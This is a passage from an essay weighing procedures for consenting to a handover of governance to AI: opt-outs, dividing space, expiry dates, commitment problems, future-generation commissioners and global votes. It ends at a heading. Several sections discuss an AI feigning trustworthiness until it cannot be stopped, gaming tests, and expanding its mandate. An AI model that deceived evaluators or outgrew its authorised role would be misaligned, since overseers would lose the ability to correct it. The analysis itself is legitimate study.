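A working opt-out would answer most of the unanimity argument, because the AI would rule only volunteers and their children. If most people chose the AI, refusers would still have little influence over humanity's direction. Teslo objects to a future in which people are "comfortably maintained inhabitants" of a civilisation they no longer direct, and giving refusers a self-governing territory would answer only part of that objection. But their complaint would be weaker than if they had no way to opt out. They have a claim to govern themselves, but it is much less clear that they are entitled to have their neighbours join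 them.

### Humans keep the solar system

Bentham's Bulldog would divide space between humans and AI. Humans would get "unfettered control over the solar system" and a large share of other resources, and AI would direct the rest towards whatever is morally best. He thinks both sides could like this deal because most people care about what happens on and around Earth, while nearly everything that could be used to create value is far away. Reaching those resources would take so long that people who care little about the distant future would give up little that matters to them.

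That is a good reason for people alive today to accept the deal, but a weaker one for their descendants, who would live in that distant future. The Sun is one of at least 100 billion stars in this galaxy, and in about a billion years it will probably make Earth too hot for oceans. Humans might want to leave long before then and find that everything around them belonged to someone else. The border would be fairly close, since the nearest star is 4.2 light years away, or 42 years' travel at a tenth of the speed of light.

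A territory inside someone else's is also easy to pressure. In January 1986, South Africa blockaded Lesotho, which it surrounds, and within three weeks Lesotho's army had overthrown its government. To be secure, humans would need not only agreed borders but also a guarantee of safe passage and room to expand.

It is hard to see who could have the right to divide space between people and AI. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars countries from claiming sovereignty over any part of space, so their governments could not give the galaxy to an AI. People don't come to own stars by making an agreement about them either. Nozick asked whether someone who pours a can of tomato juice into the sea comes to own the sea, and landing one probe in another galaxy seems to give no better claim to it.

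Nozick thought that people could take unowned things if this left nobody worse off overall, or if they compensated anyone it made worse off. He seems to have measured this against how people would fare if everything had stayed unowned. By that low standard, an AI could probably take most of the universe, since people who would never have reached it would lose nothing, and the AI's cures for disease would more than compensate everyone else. But meeting this standard would only entitle the AI to own what it took, not to govern whoever came to live there.

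An equal division would have a better claim to be fair. Mack (2026), in *Notes to Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*, reports Steiner's point that Nozick's arguments against redistribution don't rule out a single initial assignment of portions of nature to individuals. If 100 billion stars were divided equally among eight billion people, each person would get about a dozen. People who favoured AI could give it their stars and the beekeeper could keep hers, so nobody would give away another living person's share. But people born next year would get nothing unless someone had reserved stars for them, and no one knows how many people to reserve for.

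Those who divide distant places also tend to forget whoever lives there or will live there. In 1494, Spain and Portugal divided newly discovered lands between them along a line through the Atlantic, without asking the inhabitants. As far as anyone knows, nobody lives around other stars, but under Bentham's Bulldog's proposal the AI might fill those regions with digital minds, who would be born under its rule and might have nowhere else to go.

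The division would let humans go on governing themselves and would answer the complaint that human rule leaves digital minds with nothing. But it would give people no control over what happened outside the solar system, and once it was made they could do little except object. Bentham's Bulldog accepts that they would object to giant torture chambers there, and that most might be horrified if the best use of space turned out to be vast numbers of lives barely worth living.

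### Trial periods, expiry dates and recall

The third design puts everyone under the AI but lets people end the arrangement. If they really can, they have delegated power rather than handed it over, which removes the objection that one generation gives away every later generation's power. People who refused would still live under the AI in the meantime, but they could try again to end it, like voters who lose an election.

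Bentham's Bulldog questions whether starting with humans in charge is safer. He argues that leaving power with humans might also be irreversible, because they have sometimes kept harmful institutions for very long periods. He is right that human rule can go badly wrong and stay that way. But people who turn down a handover can still approve one later, while people who approve one can reverse it only if they have some way to take power back.

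Rome had an office of this kind. The Senate could appoint a dictator in an emergency for at most six months, to preserve the constitution, not change it (Rost 2026, *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*). In 458 BC, Cincinnatus dealt with a military crisis in 16 days and resigned. Rost thinks the system worked because a dictator was only somewhat more powerful than other Romans, lived among people who expected him to step down, and would suffer if he didn't. These conditions did not last. Sulla took the office without a time limit in 82 BC, and Caesar became dictator for life in 44 BC.

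Rost considers a superintelligent system with authority over a limited field, such as enforcing treaties. People could override the system and would have to reauthorize it periodically. He expects its powers to grow even if it tried to do its job. Legislatures would give it more work because it had done well, and it would exceed its mandate in a crisis and win approval afterwards. It would also keep finding that problems in its field depended on matters outside that field.

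An expiry date protects people better than a power of recall. If it takes 60 percent of the vote either to recall the AI or to renew its authority, and the public is evenly split, the AI keeps its authority under a recall rule but loses it under an expiry rule. With a renewal vote every ten years and a voting age of 18, everyone who lives to 28 would also have had a say by then.

People would have to be able to manage without the AI when its term ended. The Japanese rebuild the wooden shrine at Ise every 20 years, which lets each generation of carpenters learn from the last. People under a temporary AI government might similarly have to run the hospitals and power stations themselves for a month every year. This would be expensive, and some patients might die who would otherwise have lived, so there would be constant pressure to skip it.

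Small risks of losing control also add up. Suppose that in each five-year term, people have a 2 percent chance of losing the power to end the arrangement. Over a century, or 20 terms, the chance that they keep it is 0.98 to the twentieth power, or about 67 percent, so a handover that everyone regarded as temporary would have about a one in three chance of becoming permanent.

A trial period would reduce that risk only if it revealed what the AI would do afterwards. It could show whether the AI was competent, but it would be much less informative about whether the AI would give power back, because an AI that wanted to keep power would have good reason to behave well until nobody could stop it.

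### Why a stronger party would keep its word

All three designs have what political scientists call a commitment problem. Suppose an AI values controlling everything at 100 and controlling everything except a human territory at 95. While people can still switch it off, it would face a penalty of 50 for breaking its promise to respect the territory, so it keeps the promise. After the handover there is no penalty, and it gains 5 by breaking the promise. People can foresee this, so the promise shouldn't reassure them unless breaking it will still carry a penalty or they have good evidence that the AI values keeping its word.

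Powerful parties sometimes benefit from making their own promises enforceable. The economists Douglass North and Barry Weingast argued in 1989 that English kings had struggled to borrow because nobody could make them repay. After the revolution of 1688, Parliament controlled the government's finances, lenders trusted the government more, and government debt rose from about £1 million to nearly £17 million in nine years. An AI that needed people's cooperation might accept limits for the same reason. But English kings still needed loans after the revolution, while an AI with its own factories and power stations might need nothing more from people after the handover.

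Other AI systems might impose the penalty instead. Mowshowitz describes Barak's hope that aligned systems could stay far enough ahead of misaligned ones to keep them from endangering the world. But the systems standing guard could also make deals with each other. Russia, Prussia and Austria each had reason to stop the others from growing, but between 1772 and 1795 they divided all of Poland among themselves.

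If nothing outside the AI can enforce the promise, people have to rely on the AI itself. Rost sees a few reasons why a superintelligent system might accept limits. It might value accepting them, but that assumes someone has solved alignment. Engineers might build limits it could not escape, though nobody has shown how to do this for such a system. It might be too weak to escape them, but then it would lack the abilities for which people gave it power. He also leaves open that it might conclude on its own that keeping people's trust helps it govern.

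How sure people need to be that an AI will keep its promise depends on what they could lose. Suppose they rate their present situation at 50, a handover in which the AI keeps its promise at 80, and one in which it breaks the promise at 0. They should want more than a 62.5 percent chance that it will keep its promise, since 0.625 × 80 is 50. If they initially put that chance at 50 percent, ordinary tests may not help much. A trustworthy AI would pass, but an untrustworthy one that recognised the tests might pass 90 percent of the time, so a pass would raise their estimate only to 53 percent. If researchers could examine an AI's inner workings well enough to catch half of untrustworthy AIs, a pass would raise the estimate from 50 to 67 percent.

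Bentham's Bulldog finds it encouraging that current AI models, when asked, seem more worried than most humans about locking in bad decisions. An untrustworthy AI could easily give the same answer, so the answer is weak evidence about what a future system would do with power.

With an opt-out or a divided universe, people would need to know only that the AI would respect a border, which seems easier to check than whether it is wise enough to direct everyone's future. But Bentham's Bulldog also wants the AI to keep revising its moral views. He would accept serious moral errors inside the human territory in exchange for a better universe outside it. After a few centuries of reflection on how people there treated animals, the AI might no longer accept that trade-off. To be safe, people would need it never to reconsider its promise, which would be a small case of the lock-in he wants to avoid.

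## Public bodies that represent future generations

Most people who would live with an irreversible deal between humans and AI have not been born. Several countries already have officials or committees that look after future people's interests in ordinary decisions about roads, forests and budgets. Their record is discouraging. Israel closed its office after five years, and Hungary demoted its own after less than four.

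### Israel and Hungary

Israel's parliament, the Knesset, created a Commission for Future Generations in 2001 and put a retired judge, Shlomo Shoham, in charge. According to the Foundation for Democracy and Sustainable Development's *Knesset Commission for Future Generations* (2017), he could examine any bill that might harm future people, and give his opinion in committee or attach it to the bill. The World Future Council (2016), which campaigns for such offices, says he could also initiate bills.

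Shoham had no formal veto, but NCSDs' *National Commission for Future Generations* notes the World Future Council's argument that he had an informal one. He could ask for time to prepare an opinion, and a government in a hurry might change a bill rather than wait. It is hard to name a law that would certainly have been different without him. When his term ended in 2006, the Knesset didn't replace him. Members had complained about the cost and his interference in their work, so the power to delay bills probably helped end the office.

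Hungary gave its officer stronger protection. In 2008, parliament elected the environmental lawyer Sándor Fülöp by a two-thirds vote to a six-year term as its first commissioner for future generations. He investigated complaints, commented on draft laws and ran his own office. On 1 January 2012, a new law merged that office into a general human rights commission and made him a deputy. The research project Converge reported that this left him with four staff and that the office had done little to influence legislation. He resigned the same year, according to the merged office's own account, AJBH's *The Role of the Ombudsman*.

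Fülöp's successors have kept some influence. The commissioner and the deputy can still comment on draft laws, and public complaints can lead to Constitutional Court review, as the Foundation for Democracy and Sustainable Development explains. One of the clearest cases of such an office changing a law came in 2020, when the court struck down parts of a forestry law that had weakened protection for woodland in conservation areas. The commissioner had challenged the law with his deputy's support.

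But the deputy can only ask the commissioner to go to court, so a government with a compliant commissioner could keep the deputy's cases out of court. The Hungarian civil liberties group TASZ (2025) reports that the international body that assesses human rights institutions downgraded the commissioner's office in 2022 for lack of independence.

### Finland and Wales

Finland's Committee for the Future has existed since 1993, perhaps because it doesn't obstruct anyone. Its 17 members are ordinary members of parliament. The government reports on the country's long-term prospects at least once per term, and the committee's main task is to prepare parliament's response, according to the Parliament of Finland's *Committee for the Future*. In *Encouraging a longer time horizon*, Koskimaa and Raunio (2020) discuss the committee in light of the common complaint that politicians mostly react to problems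 as they arise.

The committee doesn't usually handle legislation (Parliament of Finland, 2018), so it is difficult to trace any particular law to it. Its influence on other parliaments is more obvious. Seven now have a committee for the future, including those of Chile, Iceland and Uruguay. But today's voters elect the committee members, who can put future people first only as far as those voters will tolerate.

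Wales chose something between the Finnish and Hungarian designs. Under the Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015, ministers appoint a commissioner for seven years to guard future people's interests. The commissioner can review how 55 public bodies apply the Act and make recommendations, which the bodies must take all reasonable steps to follow (Minnis 2026, *The Well-being of Future Generations Act*). The commissioner can't overrule the bodies.

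The first commissioner, Sophie Howe, opposed the government's plan for the M4 relief road, a 14-mile motorway around Newport, arguing that it conflicted with the Act. The government called this "wholly unwarranted", as Clark (2018) reported in *Future Generations chief under fire for M4 relief road criticism*. In June 2019, the first minister, Mark Drakeford, rejected the road because of its cost and the environmental damage, although a planning inspector had recommended it. The Future Generations Commissioner for Wales (2019) called the decision brave. Howe's objections may have influenced Drakeford, but he might have rejected the road on cost alone.

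The M4 relief road is under consideration again. In October 2026, ministers announced an 18-month study of road options around Newport (Mansfield, 2026, *Third Menai crossing plans revived as ministers announce study*). Drakeford's own party then went back to supporting a relief road, dismaying the transport campaigners quoted in *Campaigners condemn Labour's U-turn over M4 relief road* (Mansfield, 2026). Howe's successor, Derek Walker, had already urged the government not to "take Wales backwards" (Price, 2026, *Future Generations Commissioner issues warning to Welsh Government over M4 plans*).

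In November 2026, Walker also called for a pause in approving new AI data centres until Wales had national guidance and safeguards, according to *Future Generations Commissioner calls for pause on all AI data centres* (Price, 2026).

Welsh politicians have noticed how little the commissioner can enforce. Mick Antoniw, a former minister, suggested that the office had few if any powers to hold public bodies to account, the Caerphilly Observer reported. In March 2026, the Equality and Social Justice Committee of the Senedd, the Welsh parliament, warned in *Fit for the Future?* that the Act's "lack of teeth" could damage public trust. The committee considered the commissioner's reviews an effective way of holding public bodies to account, but found that an accounting rule stopped the office from saving money to pay for them. It wanted the next government to consider letting the commissioner start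 legal challenges and having the Senedd appoint the commissioner and fund the office.

The last proposal matters most for independence. At present, the ministers whom the commissioner is supposed to criticise choose who gets the job.

### The UN declaration

In September 2024, world leaders adopted the United Nations' *Declaration on Future Generations*. Its pledges cover peace, health, education and much else, and it sets a review for the General Assembly session that begins in 2028. Governments agreed only to "take note" of the Secretary-General's proposal to appoint a special envoy who would speak for future people.

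The UN still has no envoy for future generations. Daniella Tilbury, who was Gibraltar's commissioner for future generations, recounts the delay in *Future Generations in Global Governance* (2026). A senior UN official said in late 2024 that the appointment would come within weeks. By July 2025, staff had written a job description and a budget, but the member states' budget committee had already declined to fund the post. The UN's progress page, *Paragraph 32(a)*, now lists the appointment as "temporarily on hold".

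The Secretary-General would make the appointment. António Guterres, who proposed it, leaves office at the end of 2026. AsiaOne reported in *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026) that, as of 4 December, the Security Council had not agreed on which of eight candidates should succeed him.

UN staff are setting up a network of officials responsible for future generations across the organisation, with a deadline of June 2026, according to the United Nations' *Paragraph 31*. Jamaica and the Netherlands lead a group of governments that want the declaration carried out. Tilbury thinks the European Union has moved faster. In March 2026, the European Commission adopted a strategy on fairness between generations as its contribution to the wider UN agreement. In it, the Commission promises an index of inequality between generations and a progress report in early 2028.

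The European strategy is probably the declaration's most concrete result so far. But it mostly concerns how officials assess policies, and it gives no one the power to stop a policy on behalf of people not yet born.

### Whom the officers answer to

A member of parliament gets her authority from an election and has to defend her record at the next one, but future people can't choose or dismiss an official who represents them. *Institutions for Future Generations* (2016), edited by the philosophers Iñigo González-Ricoy and Axel Gosseries, collects proposals for dealing with short-sighted politics, including ombudsmen and a chamber of randomly selected citizens. One contributor, Anja Karnein, asks whether future generations can be represented at all.

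It isn't clear whom such an officer represents. The UN declaration refers to all generations that don't yet exist, and their interests can conflict. For example, burying nuclear waste very deep might protect people in 2950 but cost people in 2050 a lot of money. The officer would have to choose between the two groups, and neither could tell her if she chose wrongly.

Future generations can't hold a commissioner to account, so she usually answers to someone alive. In Hungary and Israel that was parliament, and the Senedd committee wants the same for Wales. This protects the public from a commissioner who takes bribes or neglects her work. But it also makes her answer to the generation whose decisions she is supposed to question, and parliament may abolish her office if she questions too many, as the Knesset did. Courts would be more independent, but a judge can check only whether she followed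 her mandate, so the people who wrote the mandate would still set the standard she is held to.

Future people will be able to judge the officer by reading her reports. If she is conscientious, she may care about that, though she will have retired or died by then.

Critics suspect that an officer for future people will present her own opinions as theirs, since no future person can contradict her. The Welsh road is a good example, because people in 2060 might be grateful for the wildlife or might wish they had the motorway. The Act covers both economic and environmental well-being, and ministers and Howe disagreed about how to interpret it. Clark (2019), in *M4 decision reveals tensions over Future Generations Act*, reported that Howe arranged a meeting with the government to discuss the disagreement.

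The foreword to the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales' *Future Generations Annual Report 2025-2026* (2026) is narrated by Ameerah, an imaginary ten-year-old from 2050, who thanks the people of today: "Because you were bold, the air is clean." This is a harmless way to make the report more readable, and children in 2050 surely will want clean air. But an officer who favoured AI rule could just as easily invent a child who was grateful for it.

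Some proposals would fill the office with people who hold a particular view. In 1996, the political theorist Andrew Dobson suggested that environmental campaigners should elect special representatives for future people, because the campaigners already cared about those people. The representatives would presumably be committed, but they would also share nearly all of the campaigners' views.

A better answer is to narrow the job. The American political theorist Dennis Thompson argued in 2010 that the living should act as trustees of the democratic process, leaving later citizens at least as much ability to govern themselves as citizens have now. An officer with this mandate would object when a decision stopped later citizens from choosing for themselves, and wouldn't have to guess whether people in 2060 will want a motorway. She would therefore almost always have to object to a permanent handover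 to AI. The mandate leaves her much less room for her own opinions, though it isn't neutral, since it assumes that self-government matters more than what people might get in exchange for it.

Another answer is to limit the officer's powers. In González-Ricoy and Gosseries's collection, Ludvig Beckman and Fredrik Uggla ask whether an ombudsman for future generations could be both legitimate and effective. These aims are in some tension, because an officer who only gives advice hardly needs anyone's authorization, but governments can ignore her. If she could block laws, she would need much stronger authorization.

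The Norwegian philosopher Kristian Skagen Ekeli avoids this by giving the power to elected politicians. Under his proposal, a third of a parliament's members could delay a law until after the next election if they believed it would seriously harm future people. These members would still answer to living voters, but a bare majority could no longer rush the law through.

### Playing someone from 2060

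The Japanese economist Tatsuyoshi Saijo asks ordinary people to imagine that they live in the future, instead of appointing an officer to represent future generations. His method is called Future Design. Atmos reports that he took the idea from Indigenous traditions of considering the next seven generations in major decisions.

Yoshio Kamijo and colleagues, including Saijo, tested the idea in a laboratory game in 2017. Groups of three players chose between 3,600 yen and 2,700 yen, and taking the larger sum reduced both of the next group's options by 900 yen. 28 percent of ordinary groups took the smaller sum, compared with 60 percent of groups in which the researchers asked one player to represent later groups. The representative had no extra vote and earned nothing for defending later groups, so the role itself seems to have made a large difference.

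The first real trial was in 2015 in Yahaba, a small town in northern Japan. According to Kobayashi's *Future Design Research*, the town needed a plan up to 2060, and the organisers divided residents into a group that spoke for the present and a group that spoke for the future. After months of separate discussion, the two groups debated climate change, infrastructure and healthcare. The present group tended to start from existing problems, such as shortages of nursery places, while the future group was more willing to propose slow, difficult projects that used the town's own strengths. More than half of the measures the two groups agreed on came from the future group.

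Other places have copied the method, and the University of Osaka lists at least 18 cases, the latest of them in Hamburg.

These results suggest that role-play makes people more patient and imaginative, but they are weaker evidence that the players know what future people will want. Anyone asked to speak for the future can guess that the organisers hope they will be generous towards it, and the Yahaba players still had the tastes of Yahaba residents in 2015. Whatever the merits of their proposals, playing the role didn't give them authority to bind anyone in 2060.

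In a decision about AI, players' recommendations would depend heavily on their instructions. A player told to imagine a healthy, contented life under AI rule might recommend it, while one told to imagine a citizen who had lost her vote might not. Organisers could assign different futures to several groups and let them argue. But nobody could play a human from a future in which AI had replaced humanity, because no humans would exist then.

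### Objecting and approving

None of these bodies has a mandate that would let it approve the end of the people it represents. The Israeli and Hungarian officers could comment, delay or go to court, but parliament passed the laws. Finland's committee can draft a reply to a report, but its members vote on laws only as members of parliament. The Welsh commissioner can make recommendations, but recommending that humanity end would contradict the commissioner's duty to act as guardian.

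The Welsh Act requires public bodies to meet present needs without compromising the ability of future generations to meet theirs. A successionist might argue that if there were no future generations, nobody's ability would be compromised. But this reading would make extinction the easiest way to comply, which legislators can't have intended. The UN declaration is harder to misread, because it defines future generations as people "who will inherit this planet". A government that planned for no one to inherit the planet would defeat the purpose of its promise.

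The case is less clear if people would survive the handover. An officer might honestly conclude that an AI would keep future people healthier and safer than any human government could, and support the handover for that reason. The Welsh wording weighs somewhat against this, because it protects people's ability to meet "their own needs", and people whose ruler meets all their needs may have lost that ability. A commissioner could reasonably read the wording differently, but her support would be one more opinion in the debate. It would not settle whether any proxy could waive future people's self-government.

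Her silence would count for even less, because Fülöp's successors have a small staff and a superior who might not take their cases to court. A government couldn't treat their failure to object as evidence that future people would be content.

Even a determined officer might have no chance to object. The Welsh commissioner's reviews cover Welsh public bodies, not the British government or an AI company in San Francisco. Shoham's influence depended on having a bill to delay, and a company might hand the future to its own AI without any bill.

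## Procedures proposed for a global decision on AI

A company that handed the future to its AI would bind people in every country, so no single parliament could authorize it. Several people have proposed ways for humanity to decide together. Most of them had climate change or AI safety in mind, so their proposals need some adapting for a handover.

### A constitutional convention for future generations

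Stephen Gardiner, a philosopher at the University of Washington, proposed a worldwide convention in *A Call for a Global Constitutional Convention Focused on Future Generations* (2014) to prevent what he calls the tyranny of the contemporary. *On the Scope of Institutions for Future Generations* (Gardiner, 2022) describes this problem using a series of generations, each able to gain a little by imposing severe costs on later ones. If each cares only about its own time, the costs accumulate, and the fourth generation bears those left by the first three.

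The process would begin when "morally serious actors" called for a convention. Delegates would meet as a global forum and recommend new institutions, or changes to existing ones, to protect later generations. These institutions would be permanent and deal with a broad range of problems. Separate representatives would speak for people expected to live in different periods, over a span of at least centuries and probably millennia.

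Gardiner doesn't settle who would choose the delegates, what majority they would need, or what would happen if governments ignored them. He says the question of how the convention would acquire its standing is part of the debate, but delegates can't give themselves the authority to speak for humanity. The convention therefore seems better suited to designing a procedure for deciding on a handover than to making the decision itself.

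Anja Karnein objects that future people will govern themselves when their time comes. She would protect them only from policies that forced them to spend most of their creative energies avoiding disaster. Gardiner replies that people alive now could commit the planet to losing ice sheets and to a sea-level rise of up to fifteen metres, which nobody in 2400 could undo. He also imagines a "squandering generation" that runs down everything it inherited out of laziness but stops just short of Karnein's limit. A comfortable handover to AI is an even better counterexample, because people under a kind AI might have all their creative energies free but would never get to govern themselves.

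### A long reflection

Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), and William MacAskill, in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), discuss a "long reflection", in which humanity would first make itself safe from extinction and other permanent disasters. It would then spend as long as it needed, perhaps centuries, working out what kind of future would be best, and would put off irreversible choices until then. The discussion would have no chair and no set date for a vote. MacAskill doubts that anything quite like this will happen, but thinks people could approximate it by keeping their options open and letting different ideas compete.

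A handover would have to wait under this plan, because it would either end the reflection or put an AI in charge of it. But neither book gives a rule for deciding when the reflection is over or for dealing with people who still disagree. In 2021 the economist Robin Hanson objected that countless small changes add up to irreversible ones, so only a very powerful world government could prevent them. Gradual dependence on AI is a good example. People could still agree not to make one kind of irreversible decision without preventing all other change.

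### A hundred people chosen by lottery

In a citizens' assembly, randomly selected people study a question, hear from experts and make recommendations. The 2021 Global Assembly tried this worldwide on the climate and ecological crisis. A computer picked 100 places at random, with densely populated places more likely to be chosen. Local organisations near each place recruited several candidates, and a second lottery chose 100 members who roughly matched the world's population by age, sex, education and other characteristics. They met online, with interpreters, for 68 hours between October and December and issued a declaration that was not binding on any government.

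In a global assembly of 100 randomly chosen people, each member would stand in for about 80 million. A country as small as Slovenia would get a seat about once in 38 assemblies, on average. A small assembly is also more likely than a large one to misrepresent world opinion by chance. If 55 percent of the world opposed a handover, an assembly of 100 would lack a majority against it about 18 percent of the time. With 1,000 members, this would happen less than one time in a thousand.

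An assembly's members can consent only for themselves. Their conclusion may suggest what everyone else would think after 68 hours of study, but that is hypothetical consent. An assembly is more useful as a step before a vote. In 2017, an Irish assembly of 99 citizens recommended changing the constitutional ban on abortion, and about two-thirds of voters approved the change the next year.

### Larger discussions run with AI

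Software can bring many more people into a discussion. Andrew Konya and colleagues tested one method with the American public in *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023). Participants wrote how they thought AI assistants should handle a subject, such as medical advice, and rated each other's answers. The software selected answers that people on different sides supported. GPT-4 turned these into draft rules, which experts and the public revised before a final vote. A round took two weeks, involved more than 1,500 people and cost around $10,000. Support for the three sets of rules was between 75 and 81 percent overall and at least 70 percent in every group the researchers measured, including both main parties.

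In 2024 Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues reported in *Science* that people in Britain preferred AI-written statements of their group's common ground to those written by human mediators. The Collective Intelligence Project, whose survey on rule by AI covered 69 countries, has held large dialogues of this kind in other countries.

Looking for support across groups protects minorities better than counting a simple majority. But on a handover, everyone might agree that "AI should serve humanity" and still disagree about whether it should rule. The method also has an AI sort participants' answers and write proposals on a question about AI's own power. The AI could influence the result just by choosing which answers people see, so it would be safer for simple, public software to do the sorting and for people to write the proposals.

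### Asking every adult

A world referendum would include far more people than any of these methods. Someone would have to write the question, compile a voter register, let each side campaign, and set the majority needed. India's 2024 election had 968 million registered voters and used more than a million polling stations over about six weeks. A world referendum would need to reach about six times as many people, including hundreds of millions who have no official proof of identity and many who live under governments that have never held a fair election.

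No existing body could order a worldwide vote on AI rule. The UN could organise one only where governments let it. In 1999 it ran a referendum in East Timor with Indonesia's agreement, and 78.5 percent of voters chose independence. Militias and soldiers who opposed independence killed more than a thousand people that year, and an international force had to restore order. A worldwide vote against AI rule might need protection too, especially if the AI's developers were stronger than the governments that had held the vote.

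A referendum would leave out children and people not yet born, even with a very large majority and repeated votes. Voters would also need plenty of time and independent information.

### AI 2040

*AI 2040*, also called Plan A, includes a handover to AI. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit, published the plan in July 2026, according to Axios' *First look* (2026), and presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. Scott Alexander, who wrote a small part of the plan, explains the steps in *Introducing Plan A* (2026).

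The US president offers China joint regulation of AI. The two governments track down an estimated 98.5 percent of AI chips and move them to data centres that both can inspect. They then raise a shared ceiling on AI capabilities until the mid-2030s, when they pause at about the level of the best human experts. AI systems at that level spend years working out how to make their successors trustworthy. Around 2040, once people are very sure that this work has succeeded, governments give AI the "sovereignty layer" of government, including final say over nuclear weapons. Humans keep the "policy layer", so a president would still make day-to-day decisions.

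This is a handover even though presidents and parliaments remain. Alexander gives the example of an AI that refuses to fire nuclear missiles for someone attempting a coup. An AI with the power to stop a coup could also prevent a lawful government from taking the missiles back.

The US and China would make most of the decisions. Alexander describes the other countries as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers", who would follow the rules in return for data centres, access to AI and a share of the wealth. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the plan, quotes its rule that a majority of nations, "weighted by bargaining clout", decides on bans of dangerous training methods. In one scene, the American and Chinese presidents settle a dispute by yelling at and threatening each other. Each of the two countries can also destroy the other's AI data centres if the deal breaks down.

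The critic argues that agreements between countries are supposed to replace this sort of contest with procedures, as the World Trade Organization's rules do for trade disputes. One of the plan's authors replied that they would gladly adopt a better structure, and that muddling through with shared information would still be better than the present situation. That may be true of safety, but in a handover, weighting countries by their clout gives the most say to those who least need protection.

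Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026) explains that the plan's authors expect the 2028 presidential election to be largely about AI, so American voters might influence the plan. But Americans are only about 4 percent of humanity, and they would be voting about a dozen years before the handover. A reviewer remarks in *Plan A by AI 2040* that the plan's authors seem careful not to call the handover wise, but one of those authors wrote in the comments on *AI 2040 Plan A* that in practice people "should mostly be handing off to the AIs at this point".

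The plan's epilogue gives everyone a sellable claim to part of space. *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality* compares this to the vouchers that ordinary Russians received when the state sold its companies in the 1990s. Most people sold their vouchers cheaply, and a few owners ended up controlling the companies. The paper proposes banning the sale of claims and leaving most of space for later generations to allocate. The plan suggests a possible version of the second idea, with 10 percent of resources distributed now, 10 percent in a century and 10 percent in a millennium. This would leave something for people not yet born, but owning part of space would not give them a say in who governs it.

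### What campaigners and governments have asked for

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that development would be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". More than 71,000 people have signed it. The statement doesn't specify what share of the public would be enough, or whether "public" means Americans or everyone in the world.

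Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, presents the institute's own poll, in which 64 percent of Americans wanted no superintelligence until scientists agreed it was safe and controllable, and only 5 percent supported the present unregulated development. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, concluded that 95 percent "don't want a race to superintelligence". That goes too far, since some of them might want a regulated race or have no opinion. Public buy-in would also be weaker than consent to a handover, because people might welcome a superintelligent system that cured diseases without wanting it to govern them. Still, the signatories treat public agreement as a separate condition from safety, which is unusual.

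Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines it as AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks, or that could disempower humanity. Other advanced AI development would pause until a new federal agency had rules in place. Individuals who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty". Sanders said in his office's *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* that the American people "and people throughout the world must determine that future". But the bill's summary gives people in other countries no vote and only commits the US to seek international agreements. Congress hasn't passed the bill.

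The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which AI companies signed with President Trump in September 2026, is voluntary. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) describes it as mainly about self-regulation. In December, Reuters reported that six companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. These measures, like the limits on AI capabilities that OpenAI proposed, might make companies more careful, but they wouldn't let the public decide whether to hand the future to AI.

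The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November. Six countries and ten companies promised outside testing "where appropriate" and the sharing of warnings about serious incidents, The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*. They set no common limits on risk, and neither the US nor China signed.

António Guterres went further two weeks later, at a summit in Barbados. He asked countries to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). They could start with safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). Guterres also said that countries exposed to AI should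 have a voice in decisions about it, according to EconoTimes' *UN chief calls for global oversight of artificial intelligence* (2026).

The next day he told the Security Council that the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance gives every country such a voice, and that a new scientific panel gives them all the same evidence (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). This comes closer to consent than the Accord does, but it gives a voice only to governments, including those that don't represent their people. Guterres also insisted that only humans may decide to use nuclear weapons. AI 2040's last step seems unlikely to satisfy him, since it would give an AI the final say over those weapons.

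Of all these texts, only the 2025 statement makes public agreement a condition of going ahead.

### Six tests

The problems with votes, persuasion and proxies suggest six tests for any procedure that might approve a handover. The procedure should count everyone affected, ensure that their opinions are informed and independent, and set a threshold for approval that fits the stakes. It should also protect dissenters, represent future people, and let people revisit the result.

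| Procedure | Everyone affected counts | Informed and independent opinion | Threshold fits the stakes | Dissenters protected | Future people have a voice | Result can be revisited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gardiner's convention | Depends on the delegates | Possible | Not set | Not set | Yes | Yes, through permanent institutions |
| Long reflection | In principle | Yes, if debate stays free | Not set | Only while it lasts | Some, as later generations join in | Until it ends |
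| Citizens' assembly | Through a small sample | Informed, but dependent on the organisers | Not set | No | Only if organisers add one | Yes, since it only advises |
| AI-aided deliberation | Through a larger sample | Informed, but AI may steer it | Partly, by seeking support in every group | Partly | No | Yes, since it only advises |
| World referendum | Adults only | Weak without long preparation | Could be very high | No | No | Only if voters keep that power |
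| AI 2040 | No | Partly, through open research | No, clout decides | Some basic rights | Perhaps a share of space | Until about 2040 |

None of these procedures passes every test, although some work well together. A convention could write the rules and give future people representatives. Assemblies in many countries could then examine a proposal, and every adult could vote on it more than once, with a large majority needed each time. This combination would still do little for the beekeeper, who would also need an opt-out.

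The last test, whether people can always revisit the result, causes the most trouble because no procedure can pass it and also approve a permanent handover. A result that people can always revisit authorizes only delegation. Anyone who wants a permanent handover has to argue that this test doesn't matter, or that passing the other five makes up for failing it.

### Whether governments would agree

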